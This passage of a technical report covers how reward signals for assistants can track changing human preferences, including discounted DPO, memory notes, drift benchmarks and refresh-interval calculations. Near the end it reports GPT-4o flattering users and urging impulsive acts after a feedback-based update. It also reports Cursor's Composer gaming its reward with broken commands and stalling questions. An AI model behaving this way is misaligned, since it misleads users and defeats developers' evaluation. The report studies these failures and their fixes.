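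The proof also covers only policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, and these are much simpler than language models. It requires the starting model's answers to vary in every feature. It also assumes that B_T is known, but none of the studies of real judgements gives a figure for it. In practice, a developer could try several values of γ and keep the one that best predicts the most recent votes.

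### Tests on simulated drift

Son and colleagues simulated all the preference drift in their experiments. They tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, on three sets of comparisons whose labels they changed over 100 artificial time periods. They then measured how often the tuned model's implied scores ranked a pair in the same order as the latest labels.

| Comparisons | Simulated change | Non-stationary DPO against ordinary DPO |
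|---|---|---|
| Survey questions on world issues | Opinions move gradually from those of the US to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Nearly 10 points better, with accuracy above 60% against about 55% |
| UltraFeedback | One reward model labels the early periods and a different one labels the rest | Similar when the two models disagree on up to 70% of the pairs; up to about 20 points better when they disagree on more and the switch is late |
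| Anthropic's harmlessness prompts | Labels move from a helpfulness score to a safety score | Over 10 points better when the change is gradual |

Ordinary DPO does worst after a late switch because it has few examples of the new preferences. If the switch comes in period 81, only 20 of the 100 periods have new labels, and ordinary DPO gives those labels 20% of the weight. With γ = 0.95, those labels get about 65%.

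The set-up favours discounting in several ways. For the survey questions, the researchers kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries. They assigned dates at random, so the prompts and answers stayed the same while the labels changed, whereas in real data new models and new questions arrive along with new tastes. The simulated tastes also never reverted. For the harmlessness prompts, the researchers set γ with a formula that uses the date of the switch, which a real developer would have to guess. The formula gives 0.91 for a switch in period 51 and 0.76 for one in period 81.

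Two results suggest that a rough guess at γ might be good enough. In a simpler simulation without a language model, every γ between 0.5 and 0.97 gave an accuracy above 80%. When the labels didn't change at all, non-stationary DPO did as well as ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, so discounting older judgements unnecessarily did little harm.

Discounting older judgements may not help on real votes. At Meta, one reward model trained on all the data predicted each month's logged comparisons about equally well, so discounting would have little to correct there.

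### A hard cut-off and a date in the prompt

A sliding window is a simpler way to discount old votes. It gives full weight to votes from the last w periods and drops the rest. Son and colleagues tried it only in the simpler simulation, where tastes stayed fixed for the last third of the 100 periods. A window of 33 periods, almost exactly that stretch, ended up about as accurate as non-stationary DPO but took more training steps. A window of 10 reached similar accuracy after even more steps. A window of 50 did worse because it included votes from before tastes had settled.

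Training only on judgements made after a cut-off date makes sense if earlier judgements are useless and preferences haven't changed since. This suits a sudden change with a known date, such as a new labelling guide that reverses the old one on refusals. If the developer doesn't know when or whether preferences changed, gradually reducing the weight of older judgements is less sensitive to a wrong guess.

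Another option is to keep every vote at full weight and add its date to the prompt, so that the model can learn which preferences belong to which period. This discards no data, and in principle it lets some preferences change while others stay the same. It barely improved on ordinary DPO in the survey experiment. One possible reason is that the model had to predict choices for period 101, a number that did not appear in training. Real dates might work better, since a language model already associates "2026" with events and habits, but the experiment used only numbered periods.

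### Inferring new tastes from a few choices

Some researchers hope to avoid retraining reward models. Through in-context learning, a language model can often pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A reward model with this ability could read a dozen of a person's recent choices and predict the next one. When the person's tastes changed, the developer would only need to replace the examples.

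*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* argues that this fails for unfamiliar tastes if the examples record only which answer won. The paper describes each person by the weights they give to an answer's features. It then analyses a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models. For each example, this network multiplies the choice (+1 or −1) by the difference between the two answers' features. It then multiplies the average of these results by a fixed set of numbers learned in training.

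The average grows more slowly than the strength of the preference. If two answers differ by one unit in a single feature, and a person gives that feature weight w, that person's average choice is tanh(w/2), which levels off at 1. The average is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a weight of 4, so making the preference four times as strong only about doubles it.

Suppose the network was trained on people whose weights were all close to 1. It learned to multiply the average by 2.16, which recovers their weights correctly. A new person gives soundness a weight of 4 and brevity a weight of 1, but the network infers 2.09 and 1. If one answer is a unit sounder and the other is three units shorter, this person picks the sounder one, by 4 to 3, while the network predicts they will pick the shorter one, by 3 to 2.09. More examples wouldn't help, because the averages are already exact.

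The paper's theorem covers only this one-layer network, although the paper calls adaptation from binary choices fundamentally impossible even for expressive networks. Binary choices carry information about strength, since Bradley-Terry fitting recovers score gaps from vote shares. A network that could undo the curve would not make the mistake. But the problem also appeared in a simulation with GPT-2, where accuracy was 92.5% for familiar kinds of people and 69.4% for a new kind.

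The paper's remedy is to record how long people take to choose, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard psychological model, evidence builds up at a speed proportional to the strength of the preference until it reaches a boundary. It follows that

strength = ½ × (average choice / average response time)

When the weights are 1 and 4, the average choices are 0.46 and 0.96 and the average response times are 0.23 and 0.12. These averages together determine the weights. Adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on the new kind of person to 87.5%. The gain was smaller in real data from 42 people choosing between gambles on food items. With 16 examples, accuracy on people outside the training group rose from 63.1% to 70.5%.

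The paper acknowledges that response times may be hard to collect. For chatbot answers they would also be hard to interpret, because people spend much of the time reading. The theory also requires averaging over several people with the same tastes, and the experiments test the method on new people rather than on people whose preferences have changed. To use the method for changing preferences, a developer would have to know which of a person's choices are recent enough to serve as examples.

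### Notes about each user

An assistant can also keep written notes on what a user likes and revise them. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, 2026) built an agent that asks a question before acting if its notes contain nothing relevant, and accepts corrections after acting. If a user who used to like Coke says they now prefer Sprite, a language model finds the closest note and rewrites it.

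Corrections matter most when preferences change. Suppose a user's tastes switch K times over T tasks, and the agent's notes otherwise cover everything it needs. An agent that never accepts corrections makes a number of mistakes proportional to T, because an outdated note looks just as certain as a correct one. An agent that rewrites the note after each mistake makes at most K mistakes, one per switch. This result assumes that the user notices every mistake and reveals the right choice.

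Liang and colleagues tested the agent with simulated users, each a language model playing a character. Forty users had household tasks and 20 had online shopping tasks. Partway through, the researchers gave each character new preferences and let the agent learn again. The table shows how often each version then succeeded on new tasks without further feedback.

| Agent | Household tasks | Shopping |
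|---|---|---|
| No notes | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Notes, with questions before acting | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Notes, with corrections after acting | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Notes, with both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

On household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse than an agent with no notes, because it stopped asking once its notes contained an answer. Even the best agent failed about 30% of the tasks, although the simulated users had been available to correct it.

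#### Changes that nobody announces

Real users often don't announce that their preferences have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer a change from a life event. It contains six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. In one example, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct frameworks, but never says so. The model later has to choose which of five answers suits her now. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong answers usually fits the old preference.

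The best of 25 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. If errors had been spread evenly, 25% of wrong answers would have been the outdated one. All 25 models exceeded that share, but the average was only 29.2%. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Most failures therefore had a cause other than the change in preferences, such as the difficulty of finding any preference in a very long history.

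In a smaller test of 200 questions, the researchers gave newer models only the relevant conversations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, the scores rose by 22 and 11 points. The models often failed to infer the change from conversations that contained all the evidence for it.

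Search and memory tools didn't solve this. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the ten turns that a search method selected, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0, a commercial memory system, and 19.3% with the full history. A search for the user's preferred style of discussion is unlikely to find a conversation about a promotion, because that conversation doesn't mention styles of discussion.

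It is also unclear how readily an assistant should draw such conclusions. Li and colleagues followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and asked them, before and after planned events, to rate preferences that each event might affect. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six related ratings changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency. An assistant that rewrote its notes after every such event would usually be wrong, so it would be safer to ask the user.

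#### Preferences that expire

Some preferences are temporary, such as an interest in hotels before a trip. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests both lasting changes in preferences and preferences that expire, using 200 user histories based on more than a million anonymised social-media events. To protect privacy, each user in the source data is artificial, drawn from a pool of about ten similar people. An apparent change in one user's tastes may therefore come from combining several people's tastes.

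The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 with a tool for searching the files, scored 53.7% over the whole test. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did on the two relevant parts. The first column is accuracy and the second measures how well the model ranked posts before and after a short-term interest ended, so the columns aren't comparable.

| What GPT-5.5 could read | Tracking preference changes | Short-term preferences |
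|---|---|---|
| Full history | 73.1 | 56.4 |
| Running text summary | 79.7 | 46.2 |
| Mem0 | 56.9 | 57.7 |

The summary helped with lasting changes and hurt with temporary ones, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the same pattern. A summary may record the interest but lose the reason it would end. Summaries also lose rare details. When users vaguely described something they had seen and asked the model to find it again, GPT-5.5 scored 48.8 with the full history and 6.2 with the summary. Developers still have a strong reason to use summaries, because the summary took about 5,000 tokens per question and the full history took about 417,000.

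### Old preferences that still hold

Discounting has a similar problem with rare subjects, because a vote's age doesn't show whether people have changed their minds. Suppose a developer collected 200 comparisons about the dangers of suddenly stopping a medicine 90 periods ago, and has collected none on that subject since. At γ = 0.95, each has about 1% of a new vote's weight, so the 200 together count as about two new votes. A 33-period window drops them all. People may still judge such answers the same way, but the reward model will now score them mostly by what it learned from recent votes on other subjects, which may favour short replies without warnings.

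*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) presents a method meant to forget preferences selectively. In their example, a user changes their mind about how long answers should be but not about how formal. A system that forgets everything at the same rate has to relearn the formality preference even though it hasn't changed.

PEARL is a small network that chooses one of several ready-made answers for each user and then receives the user's rating of that answer only. It tracks its uncertainty about each direction in its feature space, where a direction might correspond to length or formality. Each rating lowers the uncertainty in the direction of the rated answer, and the network tries other answers more often when it is uncertain. Standard systems of this kind only lower their uncertainty. PEARL also raises it when the error in a prediction is larger than the recent average error for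 that user. The increase applies only in the direction of that answer and is proportional to the square of the error.

The researchers tested PEARL on PRISM ratings with simulated changes in preference. With moderate drift, PEARL scored 2.5 points higher than the best comparable network, and it beat sliding windows and discounting by 3 to 10 points. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as always choosing the answer with the highest predicted rating. Models that learned nothing after the change scored 0.480, which is lower than the 0.537 from choosing at random.

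PEARL can treat inconsistent ratings as a change in preference. It updates a user's average error to 0.3 times the old average plus 0.7 times the latest error, so a single error of 0.6 raises an average of 0.1 to 0.45. Some PRISM participants gave the same content very different scores on different occasions, and each such case would trigger unnecessary exploration. The network also retrains periodically on recent ratings, so preferences that those ratings don't cover may fade from its predictions, even though the uncertainty measure was designed to protect them.

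| Method | Assumption about drift | A rare old preference that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stationary DPO | Total drift stays within a known budget, and all votes age at the same rate | Loses its influence gradually |
| Sliding window | Tastes changed before the cut-off and not since | Disappears at the cut-off |
| Date in the prompt | The model can learn how tastes depend on the date | Keeps its full weight |
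| In-context reward adaptation | The examples all reflect current tastes | Is missing unless an example shows it |
| Notes with corrections | Tastes switch, and the user corrects mistakes | Survives until a new note on a similar subject replaces it |
| PEARL | Only some tastes change, and prediction errors reveal which | Keeps its certainty until a rating contradicts it, but retraining may weaken it |

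A developer who trains on pooled votes could borrow the idea of forgetting only what new evidence contradicts. For the medicine comparisons, the developer could ask current judges to vote again on perhaps 50 of the 200 old pairs, using frozen references to check rankings as well as thresholds. If the new verdicts mostly match the old ones, allowing for how often judges contradict themselves, the developer can restore all 200 to full weight. If they don't, the developer still has 50 current votes on medicine, where there were none before.

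## How often to refresh the reward signal

Every method for learning from dated judgements needs a supply of new ones. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes repeated rounds of collecting feedback and retraining as effective but expensive and time-consuming. Developers who refresh the reward signal too rarely serve outdated preferences, but refreshing too often means paying for changes that hardly matter and risking a bad release each time.

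### An illustration of the best interval

The calculation below weighs these drawbacks against each other. Its numbers are invented because no published study reports how fast the preferences of an assistant's users change.

In the angle model, training on the old judges' taste costs the current judges a fraction 1 − cos θ of the attainable gain, where θ is the angle between the two tastes. For small angles, measured in radians, this is close to θ²/2. Let k be the value of the whole gain over one month of use, and C the cost of one refresh in the same units. If taste turns steadily at speed v, a signal of age t is off by an angle vt and loses kv²t²/2 a month. A developer who refreshes every T months then pays, on average per month,

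C/T + kv²T²/6

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest at

T = (3C / (kv²))^(1/3)

With k = 1, a refresh that costs 5% of a month's gain (C = 0.05), and a taste that turns 5 degrees a month, the best interval is about 2.7 months. By then the taste has turned 13.5 degrees, and the monthly loss from drift is 2.8% of the gain. The average monthly cost of drift and refreshing together is also 2.8%. These two figures always match at the best interval, so the developer should refresh when the current monthly loss reaches the average monthly cost of the whole cycle.

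A drift of five degrees a month is fast. Judges who never erred would change their verdict on another 2.8% of pairs each month, and after a year the old votes would yield only half the attainable gain. At one degree a month, the best interval between refreshes is almost eight months. The best interval is proportional to the cube root of the cost of a refresh, so that cost has to fall to an eighth before the interval halves.

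Tastes may also wander without a steady direction. If the average squared angle grows in proportion to time, as s²t, the monthly loss is ks²t/2 and the best interval is

T = 2 (C / (ks²))^(1/2)

With s equal to 5 degrees after one month, this gives an interval of 5.1 months. The interval is longer than under steady drift because later movements partly cancel earlier ones. After a year the taste is typically 17 degrees from where it started, rather than 60.

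A developer has to guess the speed. The table shows what a wrong guess costs when taste really turns by 5 degrees a month.

| Assumed speed (degrees a month) | Interval chosen (months) | Average monthly cost | Excess over the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.048 | 73% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.033 | 19% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.028 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 4.3 | 0.035 | 26% |
| 1.25 | 6.8 | 0.066 | 138% |

An error of a factor of two in either direction is tolerable. With larger errors it is much worse to underestimate the drift, because the loss grows with the square of the signal's age. (With wandering tastes, the two mistakes cost the same.)

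The delay between collecting votes and releasing the retrained assistant can matter more than how often the developer retrains. If the votes are six weeks old at release, the best interval shortens to about 2.1 months, and the average monthly cost rises from 0.028 to 0.050. Changing the interval can't remove that added cost, so the developer would have to collect votes and train faster.

### Rounds that follow the policy

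Human-feedback projects started to work in rounds for a different reason, because the assistant's answers had improved beyond those the reward model was trained on. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how Anthropic did this in 2022. In each round, it collected comparisons of its newest policy's answers and added them to the old data. The researchers hoped to correct the reward models on the highest-scoring answers, where the models were least reliable and the early data had few examples.

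They then checked that the gain didn't come just from more data. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of early answers and another on the same number drawn evenly from all three phases of collection. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. Tuning narrows the range of answers a policy gives, which makes the next round of comparisons less varied, so the team collected answers from several versions of the policy at once.

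*Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar process at Meta, which collected over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of its chat model. Before each round, the researchers gathered new comparisons from the latest model. The third version, whose training examples came only from the second, was worse than its predecessors at some things, such as writing rhyming lines. The problem went away once the team added the best answers from all earlier rounds.

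#### Four rounds with a judge who never changes

Wolf and colleagues tested such rounds under controlled conditions, using a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, a small language model generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the judge model labelled the pairs. They then trained a much smaller reward model on the labels and used reinforcement learning to tune the language model against it.

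Repeated rounds reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, the judge's score fell below zero once training had moved the policy far from its starting point (a KL divergence of about 200). After four rounds, each with a fresh start, the score stayed positive even at such distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

The researchers also compared ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

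| Choice | Options compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | Newest round only, all rounds pooled, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling did best; the sample did slightly better than the newest round alone |
| Reward to optimise | Newest reward model, the average or the lowest score from all models so far, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with the smallest reward models; with larger ones, combining scores came close to pooling the data |
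| Starting point of the policy | The original model, the last round's policy, or a blend | The original model was most robust; continuing from the last policy failed after early overoptimisation; the blend improved steadily without catching up |

Pooling probably worked better because the judge never changed, so votes from round one were as good as votes from round four. If tastes had changed between rounds, the developer would have needed to give older votes less weight. The result on starting points seems more likely to hold when tastes change. Restarting from the original model removes any habits the policy learned from an outdated reward, which a policy continued from the last round would have to unlearn. But restarting also limits how far the policy can improve, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge.

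Rounds of voting meant to cover new answers should therefore happen when the policy changes, rather than on a fixed schedule. After two or three rounds in quick succession the gains fade, and preference drift becomes the main reason to collect new votes.

### Products that retrain within hours

Some companies update their models much faster. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe a recommendation system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They trained a model on five days of public ad-click records, then kept training it on the next two days while varying how often the updates reached the version that made predictions. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability (here in percent) that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one.

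| Update interval | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

Updating every five hours gained about a quarter of a point. Going from one hour to 30 minutes added only 0.02 points. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous updating improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. The paper doesn't report how old the comparison model was, so the live result can't be used to work out how much AUC is lost per hour of delay.

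Small gains can matter in very large systems. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a system with over 750 million daily users, in which a 3% improvement in prediction had a significant impact on overall performance. For this system, k in the formula is far larger than C.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains language models almost as quickly. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. In a simplified form of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

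0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best to stay silent when p is below 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Acceptance is an absolute judgement, so if programmers became pickier, the model would learn to show less. Here that is what the developer wants.

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reported a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it, as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

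#### Why assistants can't copy these intervals

Changing taste can't explain a five-hour cycle. At 5 degrees a month, the formula would give five hours only if a refresh cost less than a billionth of a month's gain. Cursor says its training method needs answers from the current model, and each update makes earlier answers slightly out of date. Liu and colleagues do want to track changes in people, specifically in a user's interest in a topic, which may change within minutes. They contrast this with language, which they say barely changes over centuries. Moving from football to cooking in an afternoon doesn't change a person's view of what makes an explanation clear.

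These products also get plenty of free feedback, whereas a developer who wants careful comparisons has to book paid judges weeks ahead. An assistant's users do leave free signals, such as thumbs-up clicks, but these are weaker evidence of quality than a line of code that is still in use the next day.

A fast update loop can learn only from what users do soon after seeing an output. Users usually respond to Composer's suggested edits within an hour, and Jackson and colleagues expect responses to take longer as tasks get longer. ByteDance has to hold records back because a shopper may buy something days after seeing it. A reward signal refreshed every five hours would miss what people learn by following an assistant's advice for a week.

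It is also unclear how fast a reward can change before training becomes unstable. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods that change the reward during training, and calls the relationship between the speed of change and the learner's stability unresolved.

### Fresh feedback that rewarded flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after the model began to flatter people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to the model since May 2024, roughly one every two or three months, each with new training. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal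 based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

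OpenAI thinks that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, says that it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

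Before release, the standard tests found no problem, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was poorly suited to catching a fault in a reward signal built from thumbs ratings. A user who enjoys flattery approves of it both in the trial and in the ratings behind the reward signal.

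This account gives no evidence that people's tastes had changed. The signal was recent and still wrong, so a newer reward signal isn't automatically better, whether or not newer preferences deserve priority. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics looked good, add a sycophancy test, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early.

Frequent refreshes also give training more chances to find a weakness in the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues found both problems and changed the reward. They argue that real users make such tricks easier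 to catch, if the reward captures what users want. Programmers notice when a command fails, but the GPT-4o episode suggests that people are much less reliable at noticing flattery.

The cost of a refresh, C, should include the risk of a bad release. If one refresh in ten goes wrong and each failure loses half a month's gain, the expected loss adds 0.05 to C. In the illustration, this doubles C and lengthens the best interval between refreshes from 2.7 to 3.4 months. Better testing before release reduces this expected loss without making people wait longer for a refresh.

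### New judges and lost comparisons

A refresh usually brings in new annotators, and their judging habits may be mistaken for a change in preferences. *Llama 2* reports that training on example answers from different annotation platforms and vendors can produce markedly different models. There is little reason to expect preference comparisons to depend less on who supplies them.

The developer can separate the two effects by having the old and new groups judge some of the same pairs at the same time. Suppose 73% of the old vendor's judges chose the long answer about sleep last year, and 60% of the new vendor's judges choose it this year, a drop of 13 points. If 70% of the old vendor's judges choose it this year, then taste has moved by three points and the change of vendor accounts for the other ten. The test requires a few hundred extra votes, and the developer has to run it before the old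 contract ends.

Accuracy scores from different rounds also stop being comparable. Anthropic's final reward model predicted 74% of choices in the earliest comparisons, 70% in the second phase and 67% in the last. The researchers conclude that judging gets harder as both answers get better. A team that tested each new reward model only on its own round's data would see accuracy fall and might blame drift or a bad model. It can avoid this mistake by keeping a test set from every round and running each new reward model on all of them. Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each Llama 2 batch, which makes this kind of testing possible.

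Public rankings call for the same caution. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* cites an argument by Singh and colleagues (2025) that old comparisons on Chatbot Arena stop representing current performance as people's prompts shift and the site retires models. A developer who says that this year's assistant beats last year's needs to have the same judges compare both models in the same week.

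### A schedule or a trigger

A fixed schedule is easy to run because the developer can book judges in advance and doesn't have to detect changes in preferences, but the developer pays for each refresh even when preferences haven't changed. With a trigger, the developer instead asks current judges to vote again on a fixed set of old pairs, and refreshes when their votes differ too much from the original ones.

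Repeat votes on random pairs are a poor way to decide when to refresh. In the angle model, with judges noisy enough that two agree 73% of the time, a turn of 13.5 degrees lowers the agreement between new and old votes by only about 0.8 points. With a thousand repeat votes, the standard error of measured agreement is 1.4 points. A developer who waited for a fall of two standard errors would typically refresh after more than five months instead of the optimal 2.7, at a cost about 60% above the minimum. Catching the change on time would take around 13,000 repeat votes at each check.

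Choosing the pairs well helps far more than adding votes. The most sensitive pairs are those that split the old judges evenly and whose answers differ only in a feature for which preferences may have changed, such as two equally sound answers of different lengths. If the whole 13.5-degree turn is towards brevity, the share of judges choosing the shorter answer rises from 50% to about 64% on a pair with a typical difference in length. Two hundred votes are enough to detect that rise and to estimate the drift speed, which the developer can use to set the next refresh interval.

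Fixed pairs can reveal a change in preferences only if the developer suspects the right features. Pairs that differ in length, for example, will not reveal a growing dislike of warnings. The pairs also become outdated, and judges who see them too often may remember them. It seems best to combine a schedule that sets the longest permitted gap between refreshes with a trigger that can bring a refresh forward. Repeated references can also correct absolute labels for a shift in standards, as they did on Arena.

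### Editing the guidelines

Developers can also change written instructions without collecting any votes. OpenAI's change to the system prompt took effect within hours and removed much of the harm before the rollback began. Editing instructions works well when the developer can state the change in a sentence, such as a new rule about which medical requests the assistant should answer. It is a poor way to keep up with changes in taste, because the edit reflects what the developer thinks people want.

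Each new written rule also needs a set of test prompts to check whether the assistant follows it. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the April update went out, but no release test checked for it.

Unlike an edit to the system prompt, an edit to the labelling guide affects only comparisons that judges make afterwards. The developer therefore has to find the old comparisons that would come out differently under the new rule, and relabel or drop them. An AI judge can do this cheaply if the new rule is clear. Keeping different kinds of judgement separate makes it easier still. Meta gave its Llama 2 judges separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety and trained a separate reward model for each, because the two aims sometimes conflict. With this arrangement, a team could also revise its safety rules and collect new safety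 comparisons while leaving most of the helpfulness data alone.

### Different paces for different parts

Monolith sends the numbers that describe individual users and items to the live system every minute, but sends the shared network weights only once a day. Liu and colleagues saw no noticeable loss from this delay, because the shared weights change slowly. Developers could also update different parts of an assistant's reward signal at different rates.

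| Part | Suggested pace | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notes about one user | At once, when the user corrects them | Nobody else's judgement is needed |
| System prompt | Within hours or days, to contain a fault | It works without training, and the developer can undo it |
| Comparisons between current answers | With each large change to the policy | Reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar answers |
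| Votes on length, layout and tone | Every few months, or sooner if the reference pairs move | These tastes seem the likeliest to change |
| Labels and cut-offs for "good enough" | Check against fixed references at every collection | At the pace seen on Arena, rejections of unchanged models rise by about ten points in six months |
| Judgements of accuracy and safety | When facts, laws or stated rules change | A shift in votes alone may reflect fatigue or influence |
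| Reference pairs | Keep the old ones and add new ones each year | Replacing them would break the record of drift |

The right refresh rate is least certain for length, layout and tone, because it depends on how fast those preferences change, which nobody has measured. A developer could start with a refresh every three months and adjust the interval after two or three rounds of votes on the reference pairs. If the votes barely change, the developer can refresh less often and spend the money saved on judges who have used the assistant long enough to know what they dislike about it.
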